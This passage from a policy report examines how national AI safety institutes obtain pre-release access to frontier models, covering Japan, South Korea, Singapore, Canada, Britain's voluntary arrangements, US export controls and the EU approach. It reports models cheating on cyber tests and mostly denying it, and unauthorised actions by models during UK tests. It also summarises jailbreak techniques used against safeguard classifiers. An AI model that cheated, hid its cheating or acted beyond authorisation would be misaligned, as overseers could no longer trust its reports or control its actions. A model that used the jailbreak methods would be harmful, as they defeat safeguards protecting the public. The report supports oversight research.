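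Anthropic's agreement took longer to arrange. Amodei discussed cooperation with the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, at a summit in India in February 2026. In May, CyberMaterial (2026) reports, Anthropic executives met a vice minister and officials from the institute and the Korea Internet & Security Agency. On 17 June, Anthropic (2026) announced a new office in Seoul and the resulting memorandum, which is with the ministry rather than the institute.

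South Korea's memorandum with Anthropic comes closer to providing for testing than either of Japan's. It covers evaluating the safety of models in Korean with the institute and sharing information about cyber threats that use AI, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic and South Korea partner on AI safety and cybersecurity*. Digital Today reports that it also covers red-team evaluations of autonomous AI agents. Evaluating a model requires using it, so Anthropic has in effect agreed to give the institute some access. The published descriptions don't specify whether this access begins before or after release. Testing whether a model's safeguards are weaker in Korean than in English wouldn't require pre-release access.

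South Korea also wanted access to Mythos, and the Asia Business Daily reported that its government was still seeking to join Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic supplied the model to selected organisations for cyber defence. South Korean organisations may have been among the 150 that Anthropic added in June, but Asia News Network's account names only Japanese recipients.

South Korea is the only one of the four countries with a general law that imposes binding safety duties on companies offering the largest models. The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties cover AI systems trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold set by government decree that only the very largest models reach. Companies offering these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a process to monitor and respond to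 safety incidents, and report to the science ministry on how they have met these duties. The act can apply to foreign companies too.

The act does not give the government an express right to test a model. The company carries out the assessment and the ministry receives the results. If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand documents and send officials to inspect the company's premises, records and other materials. "Other materials" could be read to include the model itself, but the power would still depend on a suspected breach, which is unlikely to arise over a model that nobody in South Korea can use yet. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine of that size would have little effect on a frontier developer, though the developer might care a good deal about its relations with the ministry.

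### Singapore and Canada

In May 2024 Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its institute. The centre had started two years earlier with S$50 million of public money for research into trustworthy technology, and it has no power to make developers give it access to a model. Singapore has nevertheless worked with American developers. In late 2024 its Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government agency responsible for much of the country's AI policy, ran a red-teaming exercise in which participants from nine Asian countries tested four models, including Anthropic's Claude, for cultural bias in English and regional languages. Claude was already available to customers, so this was not pre-release access.

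Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with a budget of C$50 million over five years. It belongs to the federal department responsible for industry, and much of its research runs through the National Research Council and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. It has no power to compel developers either. A government bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have regulated high-impact AI systems, but it lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session.

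Press accounts of developers' agreements in 2026 mention neither Singapore nor Canada. In April GovTech Review listed the American, British and Japanese institutes as already having arrangements with Anthropic. In June The Korea Times counted South Korea as the fourth country whose institute had an agreement with OpenAI, after the United States, Britain and Japan. This count is reasonable evidence that neither Singapore's nor Canada's institute had a publicised agreement with OpenAI by June. The evidence about Anthropic is weaker, because GovTech Review did not claim that its list was complete. Either institute may have signed an agreement since then, or tested a model without a formal one.

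UK AISI was the only foreign government body to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing. Japanese organisations received Mythos in June for cyber defence, and Canadian or Singaporean organisations may have too.

All four countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members and took this name in February 2026. The network's members have tested models together, but membership does not oblige any developer to supply a model.

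The table includes models supplied to governments and companies as well as the institutes' own agreements.

| Country | Agreement or arrangement | Kind of access | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Anthropic and the institute, October 2025 | Shared methods; no model mentioned | Japan AI Safety Institute |
| Japan | OpenAI and the institute, May 2026 | Exchange of views and methods; no model mentioned | Japan AI Safety Institute |
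| Japan | GPT-5.5-Cyber for certain banks, May 2026 | Restricted release | Financial Services Agency |
| Japan | Mythos for the government and some financial institutions, June 2026 | Restricted release | Asia News Network |
| Japan | Google's offer of Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber | Early access for cyber defence | Telecompaper |
| Japan | Request for undisclosed software flaws, November 2026 | Vulnerability data; no public record of a company agreeing | Eastmoney |
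| South Korea | OpenAI's GTAC programme, 2026 | Security cooperation; no pre-release testing mentioned | The Asia Business Daily |
| South Korea | OpenAI and the institute, June 2026 | Shared methods and technical information | MLex; The Korea Times |
| South Korea | Anthropic and the science ministry, June 2026 | Korean-language evaluations with the institute; stage of release not given | Digital Watch |
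| Singapore | Red-teaming exercise that included Claude, 2024 | Model already released | The exercise used a version of Claude already open to customers |
| Canada | Not among the partners named in April and June 2026 | Not established | GovTech Review; The Korea Times |

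## The view that access follows skill, trust and the lack of power to punish

British officials and the developers give much the same explanation for why Britain's institute gets early access to new models and most others don't. They say a developer will show an unreleased model to a tester that finds faults the developer's own staff would miss, keeps secrets, works fast enough for the release schedule and cannot fine the developer. If this is right, other countries' institutes could earn access the same way.

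Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told MPs on 8 July 2026 that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had gained pre-release access by statute. He said Britain was the only country besides the United States with such access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and he credited "state capacity" rather than regulation. He wanted to judge any new mechanism by whether it would deliver the same result. The Business and Trade Committee published his evidence as *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

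Britain's position is good evidence that a voluntary system can work. Few governments had tried a compulsory one, so the lack of statutory access elsewhere is much weaker evidence that a compulsory system can't work.

### What each side gets

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the exchange in detail from a developer's side. Anthropic gave both institutes models at every level of protection, from none to full, and early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to spot and block jailbreaks. It also gave them the design of the safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, and its exact rules on which requests to refuse.

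Testers could also see the score the filter gave to each attempt. From refusals alone, a tester would learn only that the attempts had failed, but if the score fell from 0.95 to 0.70 after a change of wording, the tester would know that the change had helped and could build on it.

The institutes then attacked the system and told Anthropic what had worked. Falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed a request could get it past the filter. Splitting a harmful phrase into harmless-looking pieces also worked. One universal jailbreak (one that works on almost any forbidden request) hid the conversation in an encoding that the filter could not read. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw. The testers also built software that strengthened weak attacks through repeated small improvements. The institutes and Anthropic were in contact every day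 during critical phases.

Anthropic already has its own red team and pays outsiders who report flaws, but it said it also went to governments for their expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public private partnership* describes a filter that Anthropic developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons, and already runs on conversations with Claude. A private security firm doesn't have the secret knowledge needed to check such a filter.

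Most countries would find this part of the bargain hard to copy. Singapore could hire another hundred engineers for its institute and still have no weapons laboratory to consult. "Skill" in this explanation therefore includes both competence, which a government can buy, and secret knowledge, which a government mostly can't acquire if it doesn't already have it.

The developer also gets credibility. A bank deciding whether to buy an AI product has little reason to trust the seller's own safety tests, and somewhat more reason to trust a government's. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation* calls rigorous testing "essential to building trust and confidence in advanced AI systems". The company had practical reasons too. IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* quotes it as saying that tests help it stay ahead of AI-driven cyberattacks and other criminal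 misuse. British taxpayers fund the institute, so the developer mainly contributes staff time and accepts the risk of a leak or a delay.

In return, the institute learns about new models early. Narayan told MPs that the security agencies use this knowledge to protect critical infrastructure. Ordinary businesses also benefit. In April 2026, days after the institute published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview, ministers wrote an open letter to business leaders about the cyber risks of new models, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026).

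This exchange can work even if no one involved is public-spirited, but the tester must be skilled. A developer gains nothing from sharing its safeguard designs with people who find only what its own staff have already found.

### The evidence of skill

UK AISI is well funded and well staffed. Its yearly budget is more than ten times that of Canada's institute, and it now has more than 100 technical researchers. Its *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, reported just over 30 and announced an office in San Francisco, close to several of the companies whose models it tests.

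The institute has also built tools that other testers use. Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, is used by several other national institutes and by independent evaluators, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. This is better evidence of quality than the institute's own claims, because those users could have picked something else.

The Star describes the red team testing a chatbot that had refused to list the ingredients for weaponised anthrax. The testers used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The journalists agreed not to name the chatbot. A developer would want a tester persistent enough to extract the recipe and discreet enough to keep the product's name out of the newspapers.

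In an answer republished by Parallel Parliament as *Artificial Intelligence*, the government says that the institute has tested more than 30 models and that its findings lead to "tangible changes to AI models before deployment". Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in its pre-release evaluations. Both figures come from the government, and neither comes with a measure of how serious the faults were or how many the developers would have found anyway. Anthropic's account is more persuasive because the company names particular faults and admits that it had to rebuild part of its defences because of one of them.

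In October 2026 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the BBC that most people he knew in technology would name Britain as the leader in testing AI models. "They are the best," he said, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*. Smith is not a neutral judge, since Microsoft had signed agreements with both the British institute and CAISI five months earlier, but he had no obvious commercial reason to rank a foreign government's testers above his own government's.

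Speed is harder to assess. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, told Narayan at the July hearing that the institute had been unable to verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that a short testing window had left it with only interim results on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail. He also said that Britain gets its first look "well before deployment", which is hard to reconcile with the case of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the institute had less than a week to test. A skilled team does more in a short window than a weak one, but the institute's skill evidently hasn't persuaded developers to move their launch dates.

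Access may also build skill. Anthropic says sustained collaboration lets outside teams learn its systems in depth and find more complex faults. If so, UK AISI is skilled partly because it has had access, and an institute that starts without access can't easily catch up by hiring. Practising on open-weight models would help, but its staff wouldn't learn how Anthropic's filters work.

### Why a tester without powers may see more

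Suppose a developer suspects, three weeks before launch, that its filter misses requests written in a certain kind of code. If it tells an institute that can only give advice, the institute will probably find several more codes that get past the filter, and the developer can block them all. The worst likely outcome for the developer is a delayed launch or an embarrassing paragraph in a report.

If an institute can fine a developer, telling the institute about a suspected fault creates a dated record that the developer knew of it. If the developer then launches on time and somebody uses the fault to do harm, that record is evidence against it. The developer's lawyers would probably advise it to hand over what the law requires and volunteer nothing else. It would be most reluctant to show the models it has most doubts about, so the institute would see least of the models most likely to have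 faults.

Anthropic's list of what it shared fits this reasoning. It included vulnerabilities the company already knew about, and few companies would volunteer those to a body that could punish them for it. British ministers have kept the AI Security Institute in an advisory role. When a peer asked in October 2025 about giving it binding regulatory functions, the minister replied by describing its research and said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use.

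The separation isn't complete, however. Narayan told another committee in February 2026 that the institute often speaks to Ofcom, the regulator that enforces Britain's online safety law, to help it use its powers well (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). What a developer tells the institute could therefore influence a body that issues fines. Developers have kept sharing, so they presumably trust the institute to pass on general lessons and not their particular faults.

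The lack of power to punish can't fully explain why an institute gets access, because the institutes of Japan, Singapore and Canada have no power to fine a developer and have received far less access. At most, the lack of such power removes one reason for a developer to refuse a skilled tester access.

The lack of power to punish also leaves the tester with no recourse when a company ignores it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which calls the institute's work invaluable, points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the public and company assessments of a model differ. Anthropic's account includes only faults that Anthropic agreed were faults. Narayan conceded at the July hearing that Britain cannot stop a model's release, but added that it couldn't stop capable Chinese models either, so it had to prepare for such systems as well as test them.

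In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds objected that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, and she asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach (Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026)). Outsiders do not know whether the institute had access to Grok before release. When an MP asked in January about its access to the latest models from xAI and three other developers, Narayan answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The institute may have missed the problem, warned xAI without effect or never seen the model.

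### Dependence on goodwill

Developers made their Bletchley Park pledge to an institute that was only just opening, so they can't have been rewarding its record. They were also slow to keep the pledge. Politico reported in April 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, and Computer Weekly reported that the Commons science committee raised this as a concern.

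The institute's technical staff then more than tripled, and by the summer of 2026, according to Narayan, it had evaluated all the recent core models from the three leading companies. A political promise had brought patchy access, and access improved as the institute became more useful. The timing fits the skill explanation quite well but doesn't prove it, because over the same period the institute also took on a stronger national security focus and the American institute began signing agreements of its own.

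In its response to the science committee's report, the government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers (SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). No such law had passed by November 2026. Narayan said in February that the institute's access was "unparalleled globally" and that he saw no reason to change its design, but at a hearing in July he called the access "very tenuous". The day after the hearing, the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (2026) reported that the school's researchers had told MPs the country could not rely on continued access to the most advanced systems.

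In September, Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (eWeek, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). By 25 September, OpenAI also looked likely to withhold a new model, and Anthropic was about to do so for the second time in a month (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The institute's staff had not become less skilled over the summer. Developers may have trusted it less after its July tests went wrong, but the White House had asked for the delay, and access returned after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who rate the institute highly, conclude that it can no longer take privileged access for granted and should also make itself useful in other ways, such as by helping a British testing industry grow.

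A tester that needs a company's permission to work also has a reason to be gentle with it. Hersey (2025) wrote in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that OpenAI and Anthropic were building "cosier relationships with testing bodies". Outside testing, OpenAI supports the institute's Alignment Project, a research programme on keeping advanced systems controllable. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, told DIGIT that the field needs independent teams testing different approaches. Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister when the institute opened, now advises Microsoft and Anthropic, according to Brad Smith's podcast, Tools and Weapons.

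The institute's best reply is what it has published. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the institute reported in July 2026 that all five frontier models it had tested for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. A finding against everyone is easier to publish than a finding against one company, since it puts no company at a disadvantage. But the institute has also published findings about particular companies, including one that embarrassed both Anthropic and the institute itself. When it disclosed the unauthorised actions in its own July tests, it attributed 17 of the 19 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, eWeek reported.

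Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 the following month. No public evidence connects the two events, and the model went only to selected American organisations, so a general limit on foreign users is a much more likely cause than resentment. Still, a tester in this position has to wonder whether they are connected, and that doubt could lead it to soften its next report.

Ministers may be more cautious than the scientists. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether Google had kept its safety commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro, the government replied that it expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that the institute was in discussions with the major developers (Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025)). It did not rebuke Google. A government that depends on a company's goodwill for its next test has an obvious reason to avoid criticising it, though ministers are often polite to large investors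 even when access is not at stake.

Parliament might be expected to check whether the institute is too close to the companies, but it has had some trouble getting a meeting. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director on 7 September that a request it made in July had gone unconfirmed until that week. The institute was dealing with its own security incident and a move between departments during those weeks, which may fully explain the delay. Even so, MPs can't easily judge whether the institute's reports have become softer, because without seeing the test results they can't tell a softened report from an accurate, reassuring one.

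## The view that the United States government decides

Most leading frontier developers are American companies that must follow American law and want to sell to the American government. Some observers conclude that foreign institutes can test unreleased models only as long as the American government consents, however skilled their staff are. Axios' *AI+ Government* made the general point in June 2026 that the American government's decisions matter most because the most advanced models come from the United States. On this view, Britain had early access from 2024 because no American official objected, and lost some of it in September 2026 because officials did.

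The administration wants to secure American systems before partners see a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, because such a model is useful to attackers and defenders alike. If American agencies have it first, they can search the systems that run hospitals and power stations, for example, and repair the flaws they find. Every further holder, even a friendly government, adds some risk that the model or details of the flaws it finds will leak before the repairs are complete. Officials gave this reason in June and again in September, so it is probably a settled policy rather than an excuse made up for one dispute.

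President Trump put part of the policy into an executive order on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before supplying it to "other trusted partners", which the government would help select. The director of the National Security Agency, the main American electronic intelligence service, decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of their cyber abilities. According to TechTarget, press reports of an earlier draft put the access period at 90 days.

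The order does not mention foreign institutes, but its timetable could still delay their access. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March, gives it to American agencies that day and plans to supply its first approved customers on 31 March. If British testers must wait for the agencies to finish, and the agencies use all 30 days, the testers get the model on the same day as the customers. That is still before the public gets it, but too late to count as pre-release access in the strict sense.

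### The June export order

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations, which would use it to defend networks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and private testers all attacked Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

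The government then learned of a way to bypass some of these safeguards, though Anthropic considered the bypass minor. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an official as saying that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the company an export control order. It required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national inside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

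Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order made no exception for allies or government testers. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5 a few weeks earlier, but its foreign staff could no longer lawfully use it without a licence.

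Leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, met in France a few days later. *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), in the conservative American outlet Human Events, relayed a report that the administration would refuse its G7 allies access to the models. But Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described Lutnick as leading talks at the summit about expanding access to advanced models. Both accounts could be true if the administration was refusing access for the moment while it negotiated later terms.

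The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, which the company described as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed restricted (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the order. His letter to Anthropic, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), said a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Customers around the world got Fable 5 back on 1 July. Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access. UK AISI had it by late July, when the model carried out most of the unauthorised actions in the institute's cyber tests.

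There are two accounts of what ended the dispute. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two weeks of work with the government on a stronger safeguard. According to the company, CAISI, which is part of the department that had issued the order, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But on 12 June the official who spoke to Axios said instead that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

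The order of the releases fits the official's account better. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was restored before Fable 5. That would have been odd if weak safeguards had been the main worry, and it makes more sense if the government wanted American defenders to start work before foreigners had the model. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the government could also watch a small group of approved organisations much more easily than it could watch the public.

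After the dispute, Anthropic made larger commitments to the United States government. It promised designated agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It also promised to provide staff to work alongside government evaluators and significant computing power for their tests. The announcement contained no comparable promise to any other government.

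### White House control of restricted releases

OpenAI had a milder version of the same dispute in June. *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House asked it to delay the broad release of its GPT-5.6 models. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would first release them to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. But the company said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026).

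On 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the White House was taking over the choice of who receives developers' restricted models. Developers had previously made this choice themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. The report cited two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner for future releases. It also linked the change to Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse in which the government and companies would find and fix software flaws together.

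The White House rejected this description. An official told CNBC that it does not approve companies' AI releases. The official said that companies choose whether to take part in tests and meetings, and that they alone decide when and how widely to release a model. This is a serious objection to the view that Washington decides, and the executive order supports it, because it expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model.

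The denial is narrower than it sounds, however. Three weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had approved the organisations that could have Mythos 5, so the government as a whole had approved a release at least once. The executive order also provides for officials to help select the trusted partners. The disagreement is over whether a developer can choose a partner that the government does not want. The official's statement is accurate if the developer can, but if it can't, the process is in effect a permit requirement. No public case from the summer shows whether it can.

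These reports concern restricted release rather than pre-release testing, but the two are closely connected in practice because the same few companies and officials are involved in both. A foreign institute may also count as one of the "partners" who have to wait. Japan's experience with Anthropic's Mythos model fits this pattern. It was the US treasury secretary who told Japan's finance minister in May when her country would get the model.

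On 4 August leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, met officials at the White House and agreed to the voluntary framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it. Outsiders therefore didn't know which models it covered, how capable a model had to be to qualify, or who the trusted partners were, and a foreign institute that wanted to qualify could not look up the criteria. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that American companies didn't know these details either.

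### The hold on British testing

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that the company had declined to give UK AISI the model for testing but had given it to similar American organisations. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of American organisations had access to the model and that it was coordinating with the government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

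On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle. Anthropic and OpenAI did not comment publicly.

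The senior official told Politico that the reason was "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the case of Fable 5 in June, when UK AISI tested the model's safeguards before launch. The official may have meant only that American agencies go first, which would still leave Britain time to test a model before its release. Or the policy may have been newer than the official implied. If it already applied in August, it would explain the treatment of Mythos 5.1, but nobody has published a request from that month.

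By the time the request became public, both companies had launched more models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day, as Kelly notes. The institute could presumably test these as a customer, but any fault it found could no longer be fixed before release.

The sources describe the September intervention differently. Politico, Reuters and AFP wrote that the White House had "asked" or "requested", while a Bloomberg headline used "tells". *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), drawing on reports in The Telegraph, called it a ban and a decision to block British officials. No account cites a statute, a licence requirement or a penalty, so "asked" is the safer description of the intervention's form. The stronger words may still describe its effect, because Anthropic appears to have complied.

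The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position. In a speech in London the next day, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that UK AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. He said Britain had worked closely with the American government to achieve this. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) adds that The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, while Narayan himself credited a recent summit King Charles hosted for ministers and technology executives.

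The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), also a Reuters report, interpreted the reversal as a softer American stance on international AI safety. The administration was becoming stricter at home. Its AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Public accounts omit the terms of the reversal, including whether British testers may start at the same time as the Americans or must wait for them to finish. That could determine whether the institute gets five weeks with a model or five days. It is also unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

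Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but he would not promise that the arrangement would last. He told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". On 17 November Cavanaugh and Camilleri still treated the threat to Britain's access as a reason for the institute to change how it works. By early December there was no public sign that the White House had renewed its request, and neither government appeared to have published an agreement that would prevent it from doing so.

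### The levers and their legal force

Of all these interventions, only the June export order clearly bound a developer by law. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* gives the order's main legal basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. Such a letter doesn't require an industry-wide rule first, so the department can act in a day. Anthropic would have faced financial and civil penalties for ignoring the letter.

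American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. If a company in California releases such technology to a British engineer in the same office, this counts as an export to Britain, known as a deemed export. Under the June order, a foreign institute therefore could not have avoided the licence requirement by testing inside the United States. A British citizen at UK AISI's San Francisco office would have needed a licence, as would a colleague in London.

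It is uncertain whether the rule covers a hosted model. A customer of Fable 5 receives the model's answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers the argument that each answer counts as a release of controlled technology. The essay objects that the letter named the models and did not identify any controlled information in their answers. The department has also said that potential access to information is not a release. The order ended after 18 days, apparently without a court ruling on these questions. A developer that received a similar letter could dispute it on these grounds, but would probably have to stop supplying the model in the meantime.

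Government contracts give Washington a second kind of influence. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, points out that a developer can gain a lot commercially from being a trusted government partner. Losing that trust can be costly. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that discourages government use of a company's products, after a dispute over military and surveillance uses of Anthropic's models. RUSI argues that a company in this position has little leverage to refuse a formally voluntary request. TechTarget also warned that the testing framework might become an unofficial requirement for companies with federal contracts. Still, there is no public evidence that an official threatened anyone's contract over British access.

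Informal requests have no legal force, but OpenAI complied with one in June and Anthropic apparently did in September. The history of the export order helps explain why. Officials first asked Anthropic to pause a release, Anthropic went ahead, and a binding order followed three days after the launch. The Commerce Department keeps the power to restrict access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Any developer that receives a request now knows that a binding order could follow, even if officials don't mention one.

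A developer may also comply because it agrees that American systems should come first, or because it wants to keep good relations with the agencies that help test its models. Outsiders cannot distinguish willing agreement from reluctant obedience, so the September episode is weaker evidence of American control than the June order. The timing of the September episode is more persuasive, because British access shrank and returned as the US government's wishes changed.

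### Objections to American control

In June, Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to stop a dangerous release, but it objected to how the US government had acted. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the company said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". After the government withdrew the order, the company added that the rules should apply equally to all frontier developers.

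A statutory process would help foreign institutes too. An institute that loses access now has no published test to meet, no deadline for a decision and nobody to appeal to. Under a statute, it could at least ask for an exemption for government testers. But Congress could just as easily write a law that put foreign testers last, and a clear rule like that would be harder to reverse than a request from a White House office. Britain recovered its access within weeks partly because no law had to be changed.

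The best argument for the government's method is speed. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* considers the case in which officials believe a fault could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities. The cautious course is then to stop access first and argue about the technical details later, because nobody can undo the harm. This justifies a sudden order covering a model already on sale. It is a weaker justification for keeping an unreleased model from a few government testers, whose job is to find such faults in time to repair them.

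The administration could answer that testers also pose risks. After the unauthorised actions in UK AISI's July tests, American officials might reasonably have wanted assurances before the institute received anything more capable. No official is on record as giving that reason, but Narayan's October announcement came 11 days after the institute said it could resume most of its evaluations, so the incident may have mattered more than either government has admitted.

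The delay also weakens an ally's defences, because the bodies that protect British networks use the institute's measurements. Mythos 5.1 launched 41 days before Narayan's announcement. If the length of cyber task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the institute estimates, it would grow by about a fifth in that period (2^(41/143) ≈ 1.22). This is only a rough guide to what Britain missed, since the institute had other models to study in the meantime. In the same October speech, Narayan called it likely, "if not inevitable", that someone would breach Britain's own cyber defences, as Japan Today reports. He also said two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots.

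A delay harms an ally mainly once the model goes on general sale. While only American agencies have the model, foreign attackers can't use it either, so the ally loses little by waiting. By the time it goes on sale, American defenders may have had it for 30 days and British defenders not at all. Attackers looking for easy targets would then have reason to turn to the countries that had waited. Shared software reduces the problem somewhat, because repairs that American agencies arrange for widely used programs also protect British users, but this doesn't help with software that only a British ministry uses.

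Some allies want to join the American system. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set the controls, so that everyone applies similar standards and nobody has them imposed. Others are looking for alternatives. RUSI notes that a group of British companies, including the arms maker BAE Systems, has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Such a model would be slow and expensive to build, and testing it would teach an institute little about Claude.

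Opposition has also come from close to the White House. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, warned in June that restricting the best American models would undercut the president's own strategy for winning the AI race. His argument is mostly about customers, but it also applies to testers, because a foreign government that can't examine American models before release has less reason to trust them over other countries' products.

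The view that the United States government decides explains interruptions in access better than it explains which institutes usually have it. The June order treated Britain, Japan and Canada alike, as foreign countries, so it can't explain why Britain had been testing unreleased models for two years while Japan and Canada had no known access to them. American consent may be necessary for a foreign institute to get early access, but the other institutes' experience suggests that it isn't sufficient. There is no public record of an American official asking a developer to keep an unreleased model from the Canadian institute, or of a developer offering it one.

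## The view that access should be a legal duty, as in the European Union

Britain's institute can see an unreleased model only if the developer agrees and American officials do not object. Supporters of the European approach argue that public safety should not depend on this kind of favour. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital in Lyon, the hospital's patients suffer whether or not the developer is on good terms with the French government. On this view, a government that has to deal with the damage should have a legal right to access.

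The EU also has the leverage to insist on access, because few developers would willingly give up a market of about 450 million people. Singapore could pass the same law, but a developer would lose much less by leaving. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that from August 2026 "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory", according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. But mandatory access can come late, and the law gives the EU AI Office much clearer rights over released models than unreleased ones.

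### The powers in the AI Act

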